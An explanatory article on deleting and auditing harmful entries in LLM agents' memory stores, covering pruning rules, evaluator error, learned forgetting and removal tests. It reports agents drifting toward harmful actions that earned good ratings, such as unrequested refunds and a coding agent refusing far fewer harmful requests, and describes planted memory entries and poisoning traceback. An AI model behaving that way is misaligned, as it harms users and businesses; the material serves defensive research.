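# Deleting harmful stored experiences from AI agents with memory, and verifying the deletion

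## How agents store past cases and what deleting one can mean

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained to produce text, plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a payment system. Many agents also have a memory store, a database outside the model that holds records of past tasks and conversations, which the agent consults when something similar comes up. The store lets an agent improve with practice even though nobody retrains the model. It also lets one bad record influence the agent's work for months. A database command can delete that record, but by the time anyone notices the problem, the agent has often read the record many times and written other records after reading it.

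Researchers have worked more on adding to these stores than on deleting from them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works by the stages of memory they touch on. Of these, 269 touch on retrieval, 66 on forgetting, and 27 on rollback, which reverses the effects of a bad record.

### The memory loop

When a customer asks an agent for a refund, the agent's software converts the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of stored tasks. It picks the few most similar records (this step is called retrieval) and copies them into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. The model then uses these records as examples while it works on the new task. When it has finished, the software decides whether to save the task, and the agent's handling of it, as a new record. If it does,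 it may retrieve that record when the next customer writes.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this loop in three agents. Each stored case pairs a query with what the agent did in response. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and it reads four past cases for every new question. A network-intrusion detector reads three, and a driving agent reads only the closest one.

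Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, add the outcome, so that a stored case has three parts: the situation *s*, the action *a* and a reward *r* that scores the result. They express the agent's behaviour as a weighted average over its store *M*:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over every case c in M.

Here μ is the probability that the agent retrieves case *c* in situation *s*, and p is the probability that the model takes action *a* after reading *c*. Deleting a case removes its term from the sum and redistributes its retrieval probability among the remaining cases. It does not change a later case whose action the model chose while reading the deleted one. That later case has its own term, which may closely resemble the deleted term because models tend to copy the cases they retrieve.

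### Raw cases, derived memories and weights

A raw case records the situation in one task, what the agent did and, often, how it turned out. Commercial systems usually store more than this. The *episodic memory strategy* documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a service that also writes "reflections" in the background. These draw on many episodes to record, for instance, which combinations of tools tend to succeed at a given kind of task. Even the record of a single episode contains some interpretation, since AWS lists its parts as situation, intent, assessment, justification and reflection.

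A derived memory is any summary, fact, rule, skill or later case that the agent wrote with earlier records in its prompt. A case can be both raw and derived, because it records a real task that the agent handled under the influence of older cases. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) report a run in which a model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. They also planted 35 secrets in the conversations. In the memories that a small model derived, 14 of the secrets appeared word for word and the topics of 22 appeared, so searching for a secret's wording would miss some of the memories derived from it. They call a record and everything derived from it, directly or through other derived memories, the record's lineage closure, or closure for short.

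Both kinds of memory differ from the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts memory in visible, editable units with memory in the weights, where adding anything new requires costly retraining. In the loop above, reading a stored case doesn't change the weights, so if the text disappears from every prompt, the model retains nothing from it. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of training data from the weights, is a separate and harder problem.

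Information from a stored case can also persist outside its memory record. Zhou and colleagues don't change the language model, but their method can train a small network on past retrievals to choose which cases to retrieve. The software that runs a model also caches the numerical state the model computed while reading earlier text, to avoid recomputing it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, list this cache, running summaries and unfinished plans among the places where information remains after a memory record is deleted.

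### Four kinds of harmful entry

A *mistaken* entry records a poor decision, or one that the evaluator (the person, program or model that judges outcomes) wrongly marked as good. An *outdated* entry was right when the agent wrote it, but may, for example, follow a return policy that the shop has since replaced. Often nothing in the record marks it as expired. A *planted* entry is one that an attacker got the agent to store, perhaps through an ordinary conversation or a doctored web page. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such an entry can take effect in sessions long after the original one. A *private* entry may be accurate, current and useful, but it holds something, such as a home address or a door code, that the person concerned no longer wants the agent to have.

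An invented example shows how a mistaken entry can spread. A shop's support agent holds 1,000 stored cases. In case 212, it paid a $480 refund without checking the purchase date, and the evaluator recorded the case as a success. The agent later wrote a summary, S, from 20 cases including 212, and then a rule, R, from S. It wrote cases 305 and 318 with case 212 in the prompt. It wrote case 340 with R in the prompt, but that prompt also contained the official refund policy. Nobody attacked this agent, and case 212 describes the payment accurately, but its success label is wrong.

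Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a service agent whose memory links refunds with good customer ratings, and which then offers refunds that nobody asked for. They also built 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a hand-written history of actions and feedback. In more than 60% of these cases, leading models of that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agent memory, includes a similar failure in which an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who had signed for their goods.

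In these examples, the harm can come from what the agent concludes from a series of accurate records, and then deleting any one of them would change little. Shao and colleagues found an extreme instance in a coding agent that distilled strategies from its own past work over three rounds. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it had any memory and 54.4% with the distilled strategies in its prompt. The phrase "the harmful entry" is a reasonable description of case 212 but a poor one of the problem in that coding agent.

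### Five meanings of "deleted"

In the weakest form of deletion, an operator leaves case 212 on disk but makes it *hidden from retrieval*, so searches skip it. Kumiho, a memory system covered in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), does this by keeping old versions of a memory for auditing and leaving deprecated ones out of normal retrieval unless somebody explicitly requests them. Some developers use "forgetting" for an even weaker method, in which they lower the weight of little-used records so that these fade from search results over time. Ding and colleagues point out that the right query can still bring a faded record back.

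*Record removed* is closer to what people expect of a delete button. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) calls it exact source-record deletion, meaning that the system erases the addressed entry with its text and verifies that the entry is gone. Even then, whether the text appears to be gone can depend on which command a developer uses. In Google Cloud's hosted memory for agents, looking up a deleted memory returns a "404 Not Found" error, but another command still lists the memory's original and updated text, according to the *Memory revisions* documentation. Developers can read those old versions, and restore the memory from them, for up to 48 hours after the deletion.

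With *derived memories removed*, the operator removes the whole closure, meaning the original record and everything derived from it. Saleh and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an example. A user tells an agent a private code, the agent writes a summary that repeats it, and the user deletes the original message. In a later session, the agent can still read the code in the summary. Ding and colleagues describe an interface that displays an agent's memories as objects users can edit or delete. They note that deleting an object here also removes it from the screen but leaves the summaries and embeddings made from it.

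*Data unrecoverable from storage* means that someone who bypasses the agent and opens its files cannot recover the deleted data. Deleted rows can remain in unused database pages, old embeddings can remain in the search index, and backups can contain both. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer, and found that its delete operation writes the deleted memory's text into a history table. Under the standard they propose, someone who steals the entire storage after the deletion request, along with the system's current encryption keys, should learn nothing about the forgotten input or any memory derived from it.

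In the strongest sense of deletion, the agent behaves as if the record had never existed. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gave an early precise definition of this for any organisation that collects data. It compares a real world, in which a person hands over data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world in which that person stays silent throughout. Deletion succeeds if the organisation's stored state and its communications with everyone else have the same probability distribution in both worlds, or very nearly. An organisation that has passed the data on to a third party fails this test. Services that reveal some user information as part of their ordinary function also fail, so *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) proposes a looser definition.

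Yao and colleagues apply the idea to a running agent. R is the agent's state at the end of a session in which it read some item *z*, and R⁻ᶻ is the state of an identical agent that received the same inputs without *z*. A forgetting operation U is exact if U(R, z) = R⁻ᶻ. If the model picks its words partly at random, the two states need not match, but the future behaviour of the two agents must differ by no more than a small amount ε.

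Deletion in this sense requires more than removing every affected case. Suppose the shop deletes case 212 and everything in its closure, including case 305. The twin would also have served the customer in case 305, probably by checking the date, and would now hold a sound record of doing so. The cleaned agent has no record of serving that customer. To make it match the twin, somebody has to reconstruct the record the twin would hold.

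Yao and colleagues hold all other inputs fixed in their comparison, but in a shop some of those inputs are replies to what the agent did. A customer who thanked the agent for an improper refund would have written something else to the twin. Changing the agent's memory also cannot recover the $480. Ding and colleagues treat such payments as external effects that no internal mechanism can undo.

Real tools can achieve some of the later of these five meanings of deletion without achieving the earlier ones. An operator who encrypts every record under its own key can destroy the key to case 212 and make the case unreadable in every backup, while the agent goes on using S. An agent could also behave exactly like its twin while a forgotten disk still holds the case. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction among the things that can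 survive a deletion: readable content, influence on the agent's decisions, and material such as summaries or skills from which the target could be reconstructed. Evidence that one of these is gone does not show whether the others remain.

How thorough a deletion needs to be depends on what is wrong with the record. A shop that only wants better decisions can leave case 212 on a backup tape, but it needs to stop the agent from reading the case. It also needs to deal with S and R, because a rule derived from a bad case can mislead the agent even after the case is deleted. Hiding an outdated entry is often better than removing it. Lin and colleagues observe that a former policy may matter to a historical audit and still be unfit to guide a current task. Investigators of a planted entry usually want to quarantine it first, which keeps the record as evidence but stops the agent from retrieving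 it, and then delete the entry and its derivatives.

Private data calls for the most thorough deletion. A promise that the agent will not retrieve an address is of little use to a person who wants it erased if a stolen backup would still reveal it, and a copy in a summary matters as much as the one in the original message. The law may require less. Garg and colleagues read the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as requiring deletion of the data itself but not of what an organisation has derived from it by processing, and they present their own definition as going further. In daily work, operators seldom have to deliver behaviour identical to the twin's. It is mainly useful as a standard of comparison, because it gives testers a definite description of complete forgetting.

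A company may also face conflicting demands over a single record. Case 212 documents a payment, and Garg and colleagues mention that the law may require a company to keep payment information as evidence in a trial, even if the customer has asked it to erase that information.

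## Routine rules for dropping bad cases

Operators can't delete a bad record such as case 212 until someone notices that it is bad, and nobody reads every record in a store of thousands. They can instead have a program routinely delete bad records by applying a fixed rule to each one, without waiting for a complaint or investigation. Researchers were designing such rules decades before language models existed.

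### Deletion in case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI in which a program solves a problem by finding a similar one it has already solved and adapting the old solution. These programs slowed down as they collected cases, because each new problem required a longer search. Researchers called this the utility problem, in which searching for relevant knowledge takes more work than applying it saves. Developers responded by deleting cases at random or deleting those that saved too little work to justify the search.

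In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) showed experimentally that such deletion keeps a program fast but can damage its competence, the range of problems it can solve. They therefore sorted cases by what the program would lose without them. A pivotal case solves a problem that no other stored case can solve, while an auxiliary case solves only problems that some other case also covers. Their first policy deletes auxiliary cases before any others and pivotal cases last. Their second does the same, but uses the older measure of time saved to choose among cases of the same kind.

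Both policies protect coverage without checking whether the stored solutions are right. If case 212 is the shop's only record of a refund request for an old purchase, it counts as pivotal, and a competence rule would delete it last. In *Remembering Why to Remember*, Leake and Wilson (2000) pointed out that a compact set of cases with good coverage does not always perform well in practice, especially when some problems come up far more often than others. They argued for tying decisions about adding and deleting cases more directly to performance.

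One rule that does look for wrong or misleading cases came from work on spam filters that label a new email by looking at the most similar stored emails. Older clean-up methods delete a stored email if its neighbours would give it the wrong label. *Blame-Based Noise Reduction* (Pasquier, Delany and Cunningham, 2005) instead looks for stored emails that cause other emails to get the wrong label. For each stored email, the method lists the emails it helps to misclassify. Starting with the email that has the longest list, the method deletes a stored email only if the emails it helped to classify correctly are still classified correctly without it.

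The difference matters in a store where errors have spread. Suppose the agent copied the mistake in case 212 into cases 305 and 318. The three cases now agree, so a method that checks each case against its neighbours may miss all of them. Blame-based deletion could still catch case 212 because it counts the errors that the case leads to, but it needs the right answers to do so. A spam filter's developer has labelled emails to check against, but a support agent seldom has anything comparable.

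### How closely agents follow their stored cases

Unlike most of the older programs, language-model agents save their own output, including mistakes, and then use it as an example. Xiong and colleagues measured the consequences in the three agents described earlier. EHRAgent began with 100 stored cases and answered 2,392 questions about hospital records. AgentDriver began with 180 cases and planned 2,000 short driving trajectories. The CIC-IoT agent began with 100 cases and had to name the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. In most of the experiments, all three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

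The first experiments varied what the agents saved. One version of each agent saved nothing and kept its initial store. A second saved every task. A third saved a task only if a weak evaluator approved it, and a fourth only if a strict evaluator did. The strict evaluator compared the agent's output with the known right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The weak evaluator relied on a language model's opinion, which in EHRAgent was just the model's signal that it had finished the task.

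Agents that saved every task did worse than agents that added nothing to their initial store. EHRAgent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with its initial store, 13.0% when it saved every task, 31.4% with the weak evaluator and 38.9% with the strict one. AgentDriver succeeded on 40.5% of its tasks with the initial store, 32.5% when it saved everything and 50.9% with strict selection. The CIC-IoT agent's results followed the same order but ranged only from 60.0% to 63.3%.

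To explain these results, Xiong and colleagues compared each new task with the stored task the agent had retrieved for it, and each new output with the stored output. For EHRAgent, whose outputs are programs, they measured output similarity with software that detects plagiarised code. The more alike the tasks were, the more alike the outputs were. They call this the experience-following property, and found it again when they ran the driving agent on the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

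This correlation alone does not prove that the agents copy, because similar questions often have similar correct answers. In a second, more telling experiment, the researchers let AgentDriver retrieve the same cases as before but replaced the stored trajectories with the correct ones, and performance rose at once. Without the replacement, the agents that saved everything or relied on the weak evaluator fell further behind as the run went on. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the trajectories in the initial store, and performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks even though the agent saved nothing new. An agent that retrieves a flawed case tends to repeat the flaw, and if it saves the result, the store then holds two flawed cases for the next similar task. Xiong and colleagues call this process error propagation.

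Some cases did harm even though their outputs had passed the evaluator. The agent retrieved them because they resembled the current task, but that task needed a quite different output. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. An evaluator that judges a task when the agent finishes it cannot detect the problem, which shows up only in later tasks. In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in 2026, they describe the results of those later tasks as "free quality labels for stored memory".

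### Deleting by use and by usefulness

The simplest rule deletes records that the agent has stopped retrieving. Earlier systems imitated human forgetting, with a probability of deletion that depended on how often and how recently the agent had used a record. Xiong and colleagues replaced this with a fixed threshold. If freq(*c*, *t*) is the number of times the agent has retrieved case *c* up to time *t*, the rule deletes *c* when

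freq(c, t) − freq(c, t′) ≤ α,

where *t*′ is the start of the latest period. EHRAgent used periods of 200 tasks and α = 0, so a case had to go if no task in the period had called on it. This caps the size of the store. EHRAgent retrieves four cases per task, which makes 800 retrievals in a period, and at most 800 cases can survive the clean-up.

The other rule, history-based deletion, looks at what happened after each retrieval. Let Φ be the evaluator's score for a task, for example 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rule deletes case *c* when

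freq(c, t) > n and (1 / freq(c, t)) · Σ Φ ≤ β,

where the sum runs over all the tasks for which the agent retrieved *c*. The minimum *n*, set at 5 in these experiments, gives a case several chances before the rule judges it. The threshold β varied. For EHRAgent it was 0.7 with the strict evaluator and 0.3 with the weak one.

In the refund example, suppose the shop applies this rule at the end of each month with *n* = 5 and β = 0.5. During the month, the agent retrieved case 212 eight times. It handled two of those requests correctly and paid improper refunds in the other six. The average is 2/8 = 0.25, so the rule deletes the case. Even if the shop had checked after every task, it would have had to wait until the sixth retrieval to delete the case. The rule leaves cases 305 and 318 in the store. They have their own counters, which started at zero when the agent saved them.

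Small samples also cause errors in the other direction. If a good case's retrievals lead to a correct result 70% of the time, and the results are independent, it has about a 26% chance of three or fewer successes in six retrievals, and the rule would then delete it. A bad case with a true success rate of 25% would survive the same check only about 4% of the time. Raising *n* protects more good cases but lets bad ones do more damage before the rule deletes them.

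The table below gives the success rates Xiong and colleagues report for each rule, with the number of cases left in the store in brackets. In each row, the same evaluator decided what to save and what to delete.

| Evaluator | Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict | By frequency | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
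| Strict | By usefulness | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |
| Weak | None | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Weak | By frequency | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Weak | By usefulness | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Weak | Combined | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |

Deleting by frequency removed between 60% and 85% of the cases and never lowered performance by more than two percentage points, so most of what these agents had saved was evidently redundant. But the rule does not depend on whether a case is harmful. It keeps a frequently used bad case such as 212 and can delete a correct case for a rare problem, causing the loss of competence that Smyth and Keane warned about.

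Deleting by usefulness, with the strict evaluator, improved all three agents. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of misleading cases. In EHRAgent, the deleted and retained cases had resembled the new questions about equally closely, but the deleted cases' outputs had resembled the new outputs much less. The rule can also delete sound cases. EHRAgent's threshold of 0.7 was far above the agent's overall accuracy of about 40%, so a case that did no better than average was liable to deletion once the agent had used it often enough. Cases about difficult kinds of question will tend to score below average because the questions are difficult. EHRAgent also reads four cases at a time and gives all four the same score for the result, so a sound case that it often retrieves together with case 212 will score lower than it should.

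The formula printed for the combined rule doesn't fit the reported store sizes. It multiplies the two conditions, so the rule deletes a case only if it is both rarely used and unhelpful. Such a rule should generally delete fewer cases than either condition alone, but in the experiments the combined rule left the smallest store in all six comparisons. With the strict evaluator, for instance, EHRAgent ended with 248 cases under the combined rule, against 302 for frequency alone and 784 for usefulness alone. These sizes suggest that the rule deletes a case when either condition holds. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of Japanese reading-group slides on the conference version, gives the combined rule as "periodic OR history". A developer who copied the printed formula would get a much more cautious rule than the one the experiments seem to have used.

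The conference version also changes some of the numbers. According to Ida, the CIC-IoT agent now scores 85.4% with strict selection and no deletion, 89.6% with deletion by usefulness, and 80.8% with deletion by frequency, which is a larger loss than in the earlier version. EHRAgent's improvement is almost the same as before, from 38.7% to 42.1%. A fourth agent, RegAgent, predicts the output of a hidden linear function, so the researchers can calculate exactly how wrong each stored case is. Deletion by usefulness slightly lowered RegAgent's success rate, from 71.0% to 69.8%, even with the strict evaluator, so the rule's benefit depends partly on the task.

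Xiong and colleagues also tested the rules under two other conditions. In the first, they sorted the tasks into three clusters and gave the agents one cluster after another, so that the kind of work changed abruptly. This did little harm overall, but in EHRAgent, deleting by usefulness alone did worse than the combined rule, perhaps because averages from old tasks predict little about new ones. In the second, they limited EHRAgent to 100 cases. After each task it first deleted by frequency and then, if the store was still too large, dropped the case with the lowest average. It still did far better than an agent with 100 fixed cases.

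### When the evaluator is wrong

With the weak evaluator, deleting by usefulness lowered the CIC-IoT agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% and AgentDriver's from 37.0% to 34.0%. Only EHRAgent improved, by less than a point. The CIC-IoT agent's evaluator was a language model that used the traffic data to judge whether the proposed answer was correct. It had no answer key, so its task was about as hard as the agent's.

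The agent began with 100 cases and ended with 1,115 despite the deletions, so the evaluator must have approved at least 1,015 of the agent's 1,200 answers. Only about 637 of the 1,200 were right, so at least 378 wrong answers entered the store as good examples. The same evaluator also decided which older cases to delete, and Xiong and colleagues note that such an evaluator sometimes removes beneficial ones. A mistaken deletion can take away a good case that would have steered the agent away from bad ones.

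A better evaluator helps, but a newer model does not always evaluate better. In the conference version, the researchers tried three language models as the evaluator that decides what to save. The CIC-IoT agent reached 74.0% accuracy with GPT-4o-mini but only 68.8% with the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. Training GPT-4.1-mini on 300 examples labelled right or wrong raised accuracy to 79.5%, still below the 85.4% with the strict evaluator. Ida doubts that 300 labels are easy to collect for every task, especially where a correct answer is hard to define.

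In customer service, the evaluator may be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose the shop's evaluator scores customer satisfaction. The agent served eight customers with case 212 in its prompt, and seven were happy, including all six who got a refund they weren't entitled to. The average is now 7/8 = 0.875, so the rule keeps the case. More data will not correct the error, because the customers really are satisfied. If the evaluator instead checked each payment against the shop's refund policy, the rule would delete the case based on the same eight tasks.

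Shao and colleagues call the general form of this problem "misevolution", meaning that an agent improves itself in a direction that nobody intended. Their refund agent went wrong without an attacker because refunds were associated with high ratings in its memory. If ratings were used as the usefulness score, deleting the least useful cases would make such an agent worse. The rule would keep cases in which the agent gave money away and drop those in which it refused and the customer complained. The memory would become smaller and more uniform, and it would look better when measured by ratings.

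Their coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it had accumulated experience, and a rule that scores one record at a time could miss this kind of decline. An evaluator that checks only whether code runs would score the agent's stored strategies highly. One that also checks for harm would detect the falling refusal rate, but might not find any single strategy with a low average score, since many strategies together can cause the decline. To catch it, operators have to test the agent as a whole, for example with a fixed set of requests that it should refuse, and repeat the test as the memory grows.

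### Deleting, correcting or labelling

Deleting a case also discards the information that something failed. The agent paid the refund in case 212 before it had any bad example to follow, so if the shop only deletes the case, the same model may make the same mistake with the next customer. The shop could instead replace the payment in the record with what the agent should have done, or keep the record and change its label from success to failure.

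Correction requires a known right answer. Xiong and colleagues in effect tested it when they replaced stored trajectories with the correct ones, and the large improvement for agents with unreliable stores suggests that correcting cases can be worth the effort. But after about 1,000 tasks, AgentDriver did better with the strict evaluator and deletion by usefulness than with corrected versions of the same retrieved cases. Ida suggests that a similar result in the driving task arose because the "correct" trajectory there is one that a human driver happened to take, which need not be the best. RegAgent, whose tasks have exact right answers, did no better with its own cases than with corrected ones.

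ReasoningBank, a memory design that Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the third course. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, then writes short lessons from both failures and successes. For case 212, the lesson might read: "Check the purchase date before paying a refund; an earlier agent did not, and paid one that was not due." This warning can keep the agent from repeating the error, whereas deleting the case would leave no warning. Like deletion, the method depends on the evaluator, and if the evaluator records case 212 as a success, the agent will write a lesson recommending quick refunds.

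How the agent stores a failure probably matters too. Because of experience-following, a model given the full record with only its label changed could imitate the detailed steps and pay little attention to the label. Xiong and colleagues did not test labelled failures, so this is a conjecture. A separate lesson that states the right action seems safer. Neither version is suitable for a private record, because either could still contain the private details.

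Outdated cases pose a related problem. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues describe a dilemma for agents that extract written rules from experience in changing conditions such as markets. If an agent keeps stale rules, it applies them where they no longer fit, but if it discards them, it won't have them if the old conditions return. For example, a shop that suspends its normal refund policy every December would do better to record when each case applies than to delete half of its cases twice a year. It could also keep the cases that don't currently apply out of retrieval until they do.

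For an ordinary mistake, storing a lesson or a corrected case is usually more useful than deleting the original, provided that someone trustworthy has established what went wrong. Deletion suits cases that are redundant, or that keep misleading the agent for reasons nobody has time to work out. It also takes much less work, because a program can delete a case with a low average score without knowing the right answer.

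### Learned deletion policies

*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) tries to get more from the same outcome data by keeping two counters for each memory, one for successful outcomes and one for failures. The counters guide decisions about which memories to trust, suppress or deprecate. The paper criticises many existing systems for scoring a memory's importance when they write it and never revising the score, and others for relying on a language model's judgement or structural rules of thumb. The proposal is close to history-based deletion, but two counters also show how much evidence there is. One success in two uses and fifty in a hundred both average 0.5, but two uses are little evidence of how well a memory works. Suppression is also easier to reverse than deletion, so an unlucky run of results does less harm.

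*MemQ*, a learning method from the same year, accounts for how one memory can lead to another. It gives every memory an estimated value and records which memories the agent had retrieved when it created each new one. When the agent uses a memory and sees the result, the method updates that memory's value and passes part of the credit back to the memories that led to it. The share is (γλ)^d, where *d* is the number of steps back and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. If γλ is 0.7, a poor result from case 305 counts against case 212 with a weight of 0.7, because the agent wrote case 305 with case 212 in its prompt. A memory two steps further back would receive 0.7³, or about 0.34. Case 212 could lose value through later cases such as 305 even in a month when the agent never retrieved it.

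This helps find an influential bad case sooner. But the credit passes only backwards, so a low value for case 212 does not by itself lower the value of everything the agent derived from it.

In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train an agent to manage its own memory instead of giving it a fixed rule. The agent has tools for storing, retrieving, updating, summarising and discarding information. It learns when to use each one through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The training has three stages and is designed to handle rewards that often come long after the decisions that earned them. On five benchmarks of long tasks, the trained agent outperformed other memory systems and used its prompt more efficiently.

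A learned policy can use the content of a memory, which a retrieval counter ignores. An agent might learn to discard an outdated address as soon as a user gives a new one, without waiting for six failed deliveries. But its decisions are harder to check in advance because the policy is stored in the model's weights, whereas an operator can read a threshold of 0.5 and predict what it will delete. The policy's quality also depends on the reward. If the shop trained its agent on customer satisfaction, the agent could learn to discard the refusals and keep case 212, and there would be no explicit rule to inspect.

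Averages can also hide rare but serious harm, whether the program computes them or the model learns something like them. If case 212 had led to 97 correct results and three improper refunds of $5,000 each, it would still pass every threshold in these experiments. An attacker can create this pattern deliberately by planting an entry that is useful for ordinary requests and misleads the agent only on a chosen one.

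## Tracing a failure or an attack to the entries behind it

When average scores miss a harmful entry, operators often learn about it only after something goes wrong. A customer complains, or an accountant notices a refund that the shop didn't owe. The investigator then has to work out which of the 1,000 stored records, if any, led to that one bad action.

### From a bad action to a list of suspects

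The investigator starts with the retrieval log, which lists the records that the agent's software selected for each task. The log can narrow the search from 1,000 stored records to the few that the model read. The investigator also needs the full prompt, because the instructions, tool results or summaries in it could have caused the error instead.

Not every system keeps such a log. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing an agent's memory after a failure, reconstructs the list of records the agent read by running the same search again. This is reliable only if the store has not changed much since the failure, because newer records may have displaced the ones the agent read. Searching a snapshot of the store from the day of the failure avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues list snapshots and write logs among the records that support forensic work.

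The next step is a removal test, in which the investigator re-runs the task without one of the suspects. For a request *q* that led to a bad output *y*, Tan and colleagues define the influence of a memory *m* as

influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ),

where *h* scores the harm and *y*₋ₘ is the output when the agent runs without *m*. They score harm as 1 or 0, so an influence of 1 means that the harm disappeared with the memory. If there are several bad events, they add up the results.

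A single re-run can mislead because the model's output is partly random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats each run many times and compares how often each outcome occurs. The investigator also has to re-run the task with nothing removed, because one good result after a removal means little if the agent now handles the request correctly half the time without it. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar control, in which testers restore the original situation and repeat the original action as a placebo. The re-runs should use saved tool results or a dummy payment system so they don't issue real refunds.

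Some investigators judge what went wrong from the agent's logs, without re-running anything. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) took 76 programming tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three runs, and examined failures on those tasks by agents with five different memory systems. It attributed a failure to memory only if a memory had visibly shaped the failing decision, and found 115 such failures. The logs showed how the memories misled the agents, for instance when an agent applied an old fix to the wrong component. Logs can't establish that the agent would have succeeded without the memory, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that this requires a re-run.

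### A removal test on case 212

Suppose the log shows that the agent had case 212 and three sound cases in its prompt when it paid an improper refund. The investigator re-runs the request ten times with all four cases and ten times without case 212. The agent wrongly grants the refund in nine of the runs with case 212 and in one of the runs without it.

Chance is a poor explanation for this result. If case 212 made no difference, nine or more of the ten wrong refunds would fall in the runs with the case only about once in 1,800 such tests. The size of the effect is less certain. The case raised the rate of wrong refunds by an estimated 80 percentage points, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 37 to 92 points. If the estimate is right, about eight in nine of the wrong refunds that the agent grants with case 212 in its prompt would not have happened without it. This is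 a probability, so it does not prove that the case caused the one refund that started the investigation.

The test also doesn't explain the one wrong refund the agent made without case 212. Another case may have contributed, or the model may sometimes make this mistake on its own, as it did when it paid the refund recorded in case 212. The test also doesn't identify which part of the record misleads the agent, which might be the missing date check, the "success" label or some incidental detail. The investigator could find out by correcting one part at a time and rerunning the test.

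Removing a record can change more than the investigator intends. If the software fills the empty place with the next most similar case, the runs differ by the added case as well as the removed one. The agent may also lose information it needs. *StateWise* (2026) compared 150 tasks in which a single memory record was correct, corrupted or missing. Removing the corrupted record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed to complete the task. An agent that still fails after a removal may therefore be failing for a new reason, and a third set of runs with a corrected record would help show whether it is.

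Finally, the test covers only one request, so case 212 may be useful for other requests. The 20 runs also don't show whether the case entered the store by mistake or through an attack.

### When several entries carry the same lesson

Now suppose the prompt contained one sound case and cases 212, 305 and 318, which all show the agent paying refunds without checking the date. Any one of these three is enough to mislead the agent. If the investigator removes only case 212, the agent still grants 9 refunds out of 10 because it copies one of the other two. The same happens if the investigator removes only case 305 or only case 318. Each test therefore gives an influence of zero, although removing all three cases would cut the wrong refunds to 1 in 10.

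Testing groups of records solves this problem, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of records. A prompt with *k* records has 2ᵏ − 1 groups that the investigator could remove. At ten runs per group, four records make 15 groups and require 150 runs, while 20 records make 1,048,575 groups and require more than ten million runs.

*Causal Agent Replay* instead estimates Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. A record's Shapley value is how much the outcome changes when that record is added to the prompt, averaged over all possible orders of adding the records one by one. In the example, whichever bad case comes first raises the rate of wrong refunds by 80 points and the other two add nothing, so each is assigned a third of the increase, or about 27 points. A random sample of orders usually gives a good enough estimate.

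Testing each suspect alone in the prompt takes fewer runs. Four suspects need only four sets of runs, and all three bad cases would show their effect. But this test would miss two records that do harm only in combination.

The candidate records may also include some that were not in the prompt. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) trace wrong answers to planted texts in document collections, the largest of which holds 16.7 million texts. Testing every text would take too much computation, so they rank the texts by similarity to the question, divide the list into blocks the size of a normal search result, and have the model answer from each block in turn. They stop once enough blocks have produced something other than the wrong answer, and score only the texts in the blocks they have tried. The score combines a text's similarity to the question with its influence on the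 wrong answer.

Investigators need to search separately for near-duplicates, because removing an entry moves up any copy that ranked just below the cut-off. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrieve the five most similar texts and ask a language model whether each one pushes towards the reported wrong answer. They set aside those that do and search again until they have five texts the model has not flagged. With GPT-4o-mini on three question-answering datasets, the method wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. If the wrong answer persists after the clean-up, they conclude that an attack did not cause it.

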